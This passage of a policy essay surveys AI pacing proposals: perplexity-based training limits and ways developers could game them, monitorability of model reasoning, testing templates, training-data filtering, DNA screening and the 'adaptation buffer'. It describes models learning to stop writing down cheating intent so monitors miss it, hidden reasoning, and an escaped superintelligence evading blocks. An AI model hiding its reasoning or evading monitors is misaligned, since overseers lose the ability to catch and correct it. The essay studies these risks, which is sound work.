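Tokenizers distort comparisons between companies as well as over time. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would seem closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI even if their models were equally good. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to correct for. Part of Manheim's complaint is that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain how to make it fair.

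Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte, which spreads the total prediction error over the length of the file and so removes the number of tokens from the result:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × tokens) / (bytes × ln 2)

If the file in the earlier tokenizer example is 4,000 bytes long, its log-perplexities of 0.91 and 1.01 both convert to about 0.33 bits per byte.

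Developers also need a common test text. Microsoft could test its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text because OpenAI gave permission, but Suleyman calls this a special case and says that companies will need other test sets. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the text is the company's own code. An independent body could keep a secret test set and replace it regularly so that no developer could train on it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a body for AI safety standards by early 2027, and that body might maintain the test set.

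The choice of text for measuring perplexity may matter less than critics fear. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated perplexity for the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on three collections of text (web pages, code and a mixture of other material), all newer than the models' training data. The scores on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed whichever he used.

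Ivanov's main result concerns a more serious objection, that a limit on pretraining leaves post-training unrestricted. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open-weight models. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore about 52% of the overall pace (95% interval 35% to 75%), so a limit on pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress.

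Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to closed models, or that it would hold under an actual limit, when developers would put more effort into post-training and might improve their models faster than his figure suggests. But open-weight developers have probably made some of their post-training progress by distilling stronger closed models, and a limit would hold back those models too. Either way, a perplexity limit would weaken over time, as a compute threshold does, though more slowly. Regulators would have to tighten it or combine it with tests of finished models.

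Developers could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Manheim's post, thinks a company could easily do this while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z, yet it could be very capable.

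A developer could avoid a limit with a subtler trick. Suppose a model gives 1% of the tokens in a test a probability close to 1, and its developer trains it to give them a probability of e^−10, about 1 in 22,000. This adds 0.10 to its log-perplexity, so a model at 0.68 appears to be at 0.78. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage is easy, but thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. An inspector with access to the weights could look for strange errors on easy tokens or check whether brief fine-tuning removes them.

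Perplexity can mislead even when it is measured honestly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, a model that generalises well on one sequence must get another wrong despite having very low perplexity on it. A more confident model can also score better than a more accurate one. These problems are a good reason not to choose between two similar models on perplexity alone. They are a weaker objection to a limit based on average error over a large body of text, because that average only needs to track general ability roughly.

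The biggest gap is enforcement. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS adds that Pachocki set no first limit or date. He did not offer the window of 0.68 to 0.70 as the limit.

Stein-Perlman objects to the whole approach. He argues that researchers would keep finding better methods while a limit holds, and that the agreement would probably collapse if a rival outside it stole them. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would rather limit compute or require a delay between training a model and deploying it. Manheim would start by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

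### Responses by early December

Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft had already done so.

Anthropic had not published equivalent figures by the end of November. Mowshowitz urges it to do so, and argues that the figures would be useful even if nobody could compare them with OpenAI's, because they would show how quickly Anthropic's own models were improving. He suggests that Anthropic may not have published them because it had just sold shares to the public, and securities law restricted what it could say until 14 December.

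Anthropic's main answer has been to propose legislation. In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a few hours before Altman and Brockman published theirs. La Nación reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before training and internal use, independent tests, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, the waiting period against self-improvement, and regulators who can block training when a model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

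His plan includes a verifier, which Pachocki's lacks, but it needs a legislature to act. It also leaves open how regulators would know before a run that the model would pass a threshold. They could use a forecast of log-perplexity as one input, so the two proposals could work together. Mowshowitz remains doubtful, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's idea of good practice is badly inadequate, and that its race to set an example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

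The companies have not settled on one approach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed. Hindustan Times questions whether rivals and open-weight developers would accept any limit on perplexity.

### Reasoning that people can't read

Several of these controls depend on people being able to follow a model's reasoning. When a reasoning model writes out its steps, a monitor, often another AI model, can search them for signs of cheating or an attack. OpenAI calls this monitorability. A model is more monitorable if it writes down any intention to cheat.

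Some designs move reasoning out of the text a model writes. A looped transformer, for example, passes long lists of numbers from one loop to the next, and nobody can read them directly. Such a method could make a model more capable while weakening the monitor meant to catch its new abilities.

This concern became urgent with an unconfirmed report that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Pachocki said that the model's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, which would leave relatively little room for long hidden reasoning within one token. But in November, after Astra's release, OpenAI reported that its models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable. Hidden loops are therefore not the only possible cause of the difficulty, and banning them might not make the models easier to monitor.

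OpenAI's September guidelines already include one protective rule that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader lowered the score for suspicious-looking reasoning, training could teach the model to stop writing such reasoning down while still acting on it.

Other proposals would put conditions on new designs. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, from several companies and institutes, recommended that developers measure monitorability and consider it in decisions about training. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of major algorithmic advances before it uses them in training. For a useful assessment, a developer could train the old and new designs at small scale, give both models tasks that encourage cheating, and compare how much of the cheating a monitor catches. If the monitor caught 90% with the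 old design but only 60% with the new one, the developer would not scale up the new design until it had another way to catch the extra cheating that the monitor missed.

OpenAI has begun to use classifiers that check a model's internal activity, rather than its text, for warning signs. These are a possible substitute for readable reasoning, but they would have to pass the same comparison before anyone relied on them in its place.

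An outright ban on unreadable reasoning would have to define how much is too much, since every neural network does some calculation that nobody can read. A rule could limit how many calculations a model does in sequence for each token, for example to twice GPT-4's number, and require a special safety case for models above the limit. Inspectors with access to the model's code could check the number before training. The rule would miss a model that wrote plausible steps unrelated to its actual reasoning, so monitorability tests would also be necessary. The rule would have to cover all the leading developers, because one that gave up a more capable design alone could lose customers to the others.

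### Developers behind the frontier

Many companies and research groups that could scale up a published method lack the staff for a full testing programme. METR wrote its template mainly for them, and warns that the template's stricter measures may not be enough for the leading companies.

A developer can rely on cheap tests while its models meet three conditions. They must score below set levels on benchmarks of general ability, score well below both human experts and early-2024 frontier models on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and have no special training on chemical or biological data. As soon as a model fails any of these conditions, the developer must start running the full danger tests, preparing safety cases and protecting the model's weights.

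The inexpensive tests use public questions. For ProtocolQA, a test of biological laboratory procedures, the template lists reference scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o. The developer chooses a lower score as its trigger, publishes its models' results with each release, and consults an outside auditor every three to six months about when it expects its models to reach that score.

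A smaller developer can also save work if another company has already shown that a generally stronger model lacks a dangerous capability, by using that result as evidence about its own model. This is reasonable when the two models are built in similar ways, but less so when the smaller developer uses an unusual method or specialised data. HRM and TRM, for example, were far better at one kind of puzzle than their general ability would suggest.

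The template's reference scores come from 2024, so a developer would have to update them before using it. In 2025, models that ran on one gaming graphics card were within about a year of the best models. Without an update, many small developers would therefore exceed an early-2024 level with their first serious model and have to begin the full tests immediately.

Raising the trigger for full tests every year to match the leading models would be a mistake. A developer that always stayed a year behind would never reach it, even after its models had gained the abilities that made the leaders' models dangerous. The trigger has to stay below the point where real harm becomes possible, however capable the leading models are. Developers can raise it safely only when better evidence shows that the earlier level was harmless, or when society has improved its defences.

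METR's template requires a developer to halt frontier development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting the full tests, that its security is strong enough for what its model can do. For a small company, that could mean losing its only product, and the law doesn't yet require it to take that risk. A company whose model falls below the compute thresholds of the European Union and California, as some strong open-weight models do, could ignore the template entirely.

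## Safeguards once methods and models are freely available

A company that ignores the template may also publish its model's weights, which lets users remove any filter that checks the model's answers. Harm then depends on which dangerous skills the model never learned, what else an attacker needs, and how well defenders have prepared.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers mostly make models safer after pretraining, by training them to refuse harmful requests. The models still have the harmful knowledge, and further training can make it usable again. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found that safety training failed in all of them once testers could modify the models.

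Developers can instead remove dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biological knowledge relevant to weapons, measured by exam questions about related but fairly harmless facts. In the first stage of filtering, a program searched every document for a list of technical terms. More than 91% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the second stage, a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, judged the rest, using less than 1% as much compute as training the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

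The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but scored about at chance on a harder form of the biology test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers.

The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text, as ordinary users do when they adapt a model to their own work, quickly undid a leading older defence but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

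The protection is modest in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of what the models saw in pretraining, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be a bigger obstacle than compute. The stand-in questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would probably require rarer expertise. However, nobody knows how good such data would have to be.

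A filtered model can also use dangerous information in its prompt. Adding an older defence made this harder, but nothing the team tried withstood both further training and dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This matters less for facts that are easy to find, since a person who already has the right document needs the model less.

Filtering training data is suited to removing precise facts that appear in only a few documents. It seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. It would probably work poorly against cyberattacks too, because finding flaws in software depends on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

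### Making the missing knowledge harder to restore

A harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted on English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. After token filtering, it did only as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Token filtering also damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did, and it became more effective as model size increased.

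The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned about medicine. Teaching it medicine later takes far less compute than the factor suggests, because further training starts from a model that has already learned language and much of science.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make this later teaching harder. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary steps, they used some of those documents in one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical training each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

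| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

A common method of removing knowledge after pretraining never lasted more than about 1.5 times as long as filtering alone. Suppression reduced the models' general ability a little and their ability in biology, which overlaps with medicine, somewhat more.

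The trend with size is encouraging, but the largest model in the table had only about a billion parameters, and 2.09 million tokens is roughly 0.01% of its pretraining data. The extra training would be a negligible burden for an attacker who can train a model at all. The method would become useful if the ratio kept growing up to the size of the strongest open-weight models, but nobody has tested whether it does.

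Results from different studies are also hard to compare. Filtering alone lasted for 100,000 tokens in the last row of the table, but for up to 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Glarou and Jaggi measured average prediction error on medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialised questions. The models also differed in size. A token count therefore doesn't show how long a safeguard would delay a real attacker.

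All these methods protect only models that developers have not yet trained. Anyone can already download unfiltered open-weight models, so filtering a new release helps only with knowledge that those models lack. Filtering also fails if one developer of a strong open model chooses not to filter.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Researchers use them to predict what a mutation does or to design new proteins, and a malicious user might apply them to a virus. These models are much smaller than leading language models, and their developers usually publish the weights.

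Several developers have therefore left viral data out of training. The developers of Evo 2 trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings note in *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

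Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how long this kind of protection lasts. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. The decline was larger in bigger models, but most of it came from one family of viruses, and some families showed almost no change.

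Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost at most about $80 in chip time and took less than 1% of the original training compute. Anyone doing this would still need the data and some machine learning skill. The test measured only whether the model's predictions matched those of an unfiltered model, and a model that predicts well is still far from a working weapon.

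The exclusion may therefore stop someone who downloads a model and uses it unchanged, but not someone willing to spend a weekend modifying it. Governments could instead make the data harder to get. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends testing graded access to the narrow sets of pathogen data most open to misuse. Such a rule could protect unpublished data, but not sequences already in public databases.

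### Checking orders for DNA

A person who wants to make a biological weapon still needs physical materials, and laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that synthesise it. These companies can compare each order with sequences of concern and check who the customer is. These checks do not depend on which model the customer used, whether its developer filtered it, or whether the customer used AI at all.

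The least careful supplier limits how well screening works. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the Institute for Progress urged Congress in August to require American suppliers to screen both orders and customers. It also asked the White House's science office for the screening framework that an earlier executive order had requested. An American law would not bind suppliers elsewhere, so some researchers want a common international standard.

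AI can also make screening harder. Trump and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wittmann and colleagues, which showed that protein-design programs can make existing screening software less reliable. It also showed that developers could strengthen the software when they had early warning and something to test it on. Screening software therefore needs regular updates, much like antivirus software, and the people who maintain it need access to new biological models before everyone else.

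Checks at DNA suppliers cover only biological threats that require made-to-order DNA. Controlling the toxic molecules generated by the drug-design program would require similar checks at chemical suppliers.

If prevention fails, early detection can still limit an outbreak. The Institute for Progress proposes spending $80 million a year on a warning system that would sequence genetic material from travellers, wastewater and clinics, so that health officials could notice an unfamiliar disease. It also wants stockpiles of respirators, factories ready to make vaccines and drugs, and large trials of methods for cleaning indoor air. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, so much of the money would be well spent even if no one ever used AI to make a weapon.

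### Repairing software faster than attackers can exploit it

In cybersecurity, defenders can repair the flaws that an attack needs, and Anthropic tried to give them a head start in 2026. Under Project Glasswing, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave about 50 organisations access to search for flaws. They found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, and Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Trump and colleagues warn that searches on this scale can find flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them. They also note that the first partners had large security teams and close ties to the company, which most hospitals and water utilities lack.

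The Institute for Progress proposes two larger efforts. Operation Patchlight, a three-year national programme, would give AI tools and free computing power to people who maintain open-source code and critical infrastructure, so that they can find and repair flaws. The Great Refactor would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of older code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, and would secure the most important software libraries before 2030. Translation would remove whole classes of flaws without defenders having to find each one.

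A repair also has to reach the affected machines. Old medical devices and industrial controllers may run for years without an update, and a published fix can leave their owners worse off than no fix, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can prepare for a dangerous capability once they know it is coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, calls the time they have to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It starts when frontier models gain a capability and ends when widely available models have it too. During that time, people know what malicious users will soon be able to do.

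Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which need to cover only a few developers, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, which have to cover more people every year. She compares keeping such a capability away from terrorists to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when a capability becomes widely available, for example by waiting to publish weights. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner, so that preparation starts before any model has it. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because companies' own tests were showing clear warning signs.

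*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of availability. Measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. To protect hospitals from AI-assisted extortion, for instance, police could arrest the gangs, software makers could repair the flaws the gangs exploit, and hospitals could keep backups that let them reopen within a day. Backups work even against an attack that nobody predicted.

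### What defenders would have to finish in four to seven months

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open-weight models lag behind frontier models by around eight months, while Epoch AI's estimate from late 2025 was about three. Suppose the lag is four to seven months, and a new frontier model finds 10,000 serious flaws on the day of its release, roughly the number that Glasswing's first partners reported. An open-weight model that can find the same flaws would arrive four to seven months later.

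Suppose also that defenders need 30 days to confirm and rank the flaws, software makers can then write and test 100 repairs a day, and users take 60 days to install them. These three figures are invented to illustrate how the time runs out.

| | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the open-weight model arrives | 120 | 210 |
| Days left for writing repairs | 30 | 120 |
| Repairs needed per day | 333 | 83 |
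| Flaws still open when it arrives | 7,000 | 0 |

The longer lag is less than twice the shorter one, but it leaves four times as long for writing repairs, because confirming the flaws and installing the repairs together take 90 days in both cases. Small delays to wide release can therefore help a lot. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for giving the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. If the agencies immediately passed on what they found, software makers in the four-month case would have 60 days for repairs, and 4,000 flaws would remain open instead of 7,000.

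Defenders could do better by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, starting before they have confirmed them all, or letting AI write the fixes. But the next frontier model will find flaws that this one missed. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months, so over a seven-month lag they would grow by a factor of about 2.6.

Defenders also lose any part of the lag that passes before they start work. When the Institute for Progress published its recommendations in August 2026, it expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. That left about four months of an eight-month lag, while Operation Patchlight would take three years.

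Biological defenses take even longer to prepare. Trump and colleagues think that 30 days is useful for a software release but a poor measure of biological readiness, since assessing a model's risks may take weeks or months. They would end restricted access once someone had finished a specific task, such as updating the screening software or testing a new diagnostic method, rather than on a fixed date. In seven months, a government might update its screening rules and buy respirators, but it could hardly build a national warning system or a vaccine factory unless the work had started years before.

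### Whether adaptation can keep pace

Toner argues that adaptation is a better aim than trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for good, which she expects would be ineffective and harmful to freedom, though she does not promise that adaptation will succeed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* supports her concern about the burden of such controls. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. A downloaded model needs no comparable material, although some of the attacks it could assist do.

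Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell put more weight on restrictions, arguing in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that limiting access to some capabilities will probably become increasingly necessary as systems improve. They don't oppose adaptation, and Anderljung also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Toner supports delays before the release of open-weight models. The disagreement is mainly about how long restrictions should last and how much intrusion they justify.

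The case for longer restrictions is strongest in biology. The Institute for Progress argues that attackers there mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories, equipment and supplies, which AI can't produce nearly as quickly. Better models would then help attackers more, even if both sides had the same ones.

It is less clear how much models help in practice. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that, as of mid-2025, the measured benefit to novices was not statistically significant. Models have since improved on every biology benchmark, including tests of practical laboratory problems, so that result is weak reassurance. But it is also a reason not to assume that a model with a high benchmark score makes a novice dangerous.

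Adaptation is more likely to work in cybersecurity, because software patches are easy to copy, though some machines will never receive them. Defenders may also have stronger models than attackers, but Toner thinks this helps only to some extent, because an organisation must change how it works before a better model can protect it.

The buffer provided by the usual lag between closed and open models can also disappear. Toner mentions that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, much as reasoning training made an existing base model better at mathematics. If somebody published such a technique, attackers could apply it to open-weight models within weeks.

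Trump and colleagues suggest running small trials before an emergency. In one, researchers would test how a new biological model strains DNA screening and how screening companies could update their software in response. Repeated trials would show whether the updates take weeks or years, so governments would know how long a delay to request.

### Which harms the measures cover

| Measure | Harm it can reduce | Main gap |
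|---|---|---|
| Filtering and suppression in language models | Expert help with biological or chemical weapons | Unfiltered models remain available, and further training is cheap |
| Leaving viral data out of biological models | Help with predicting or designing changes to viruses | Costs less than $100 to reverse for someone with the data |
| Screening DNA orders | Biological attacks that need DNA made to order | Suppliers that don't screen |
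| Disease detection and stockpiles | Outbreaks of any origin | Take years to build |
| Faster software repair | Cyberattacks by people or by AI agents | Machines that never receive the repairs |

Filtering and DNA screening work well together because a person would have to overcome both. Suppose filtering stops half of those who would otherwise try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and screening stops 90% of the rest. Only 5% would get past both. However, people who get past filtering may be more likely to get past screening too, since someone skilled enough to retrain a model may also be better at finding a careless supplier.

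None of the measures in the table prevents people from using an open-weight model for AI research or large-scale manipulation. Both require broad abilities that also make the model useful for other work, so a developer could not filter out those abilities without ruining the model.

None of these safeguards would stop an uncontrolled system built from a new insight, either. Safeguards inside today's language models would not affect a system that learned in a different way. Its builders would choose their own training data and might have no reason to leave anything out. DNA screening and repaired software would block some of the ways it could do harm. That might be enough against a weak system that had escaped its developer, but a superintelligence could look for ways that nobody had thought to block.

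The adaptation buffer would not help either, because it depends on people noticing a weaker or more expensive version first, and Byrnes does not expect them to. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools used by other people, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.
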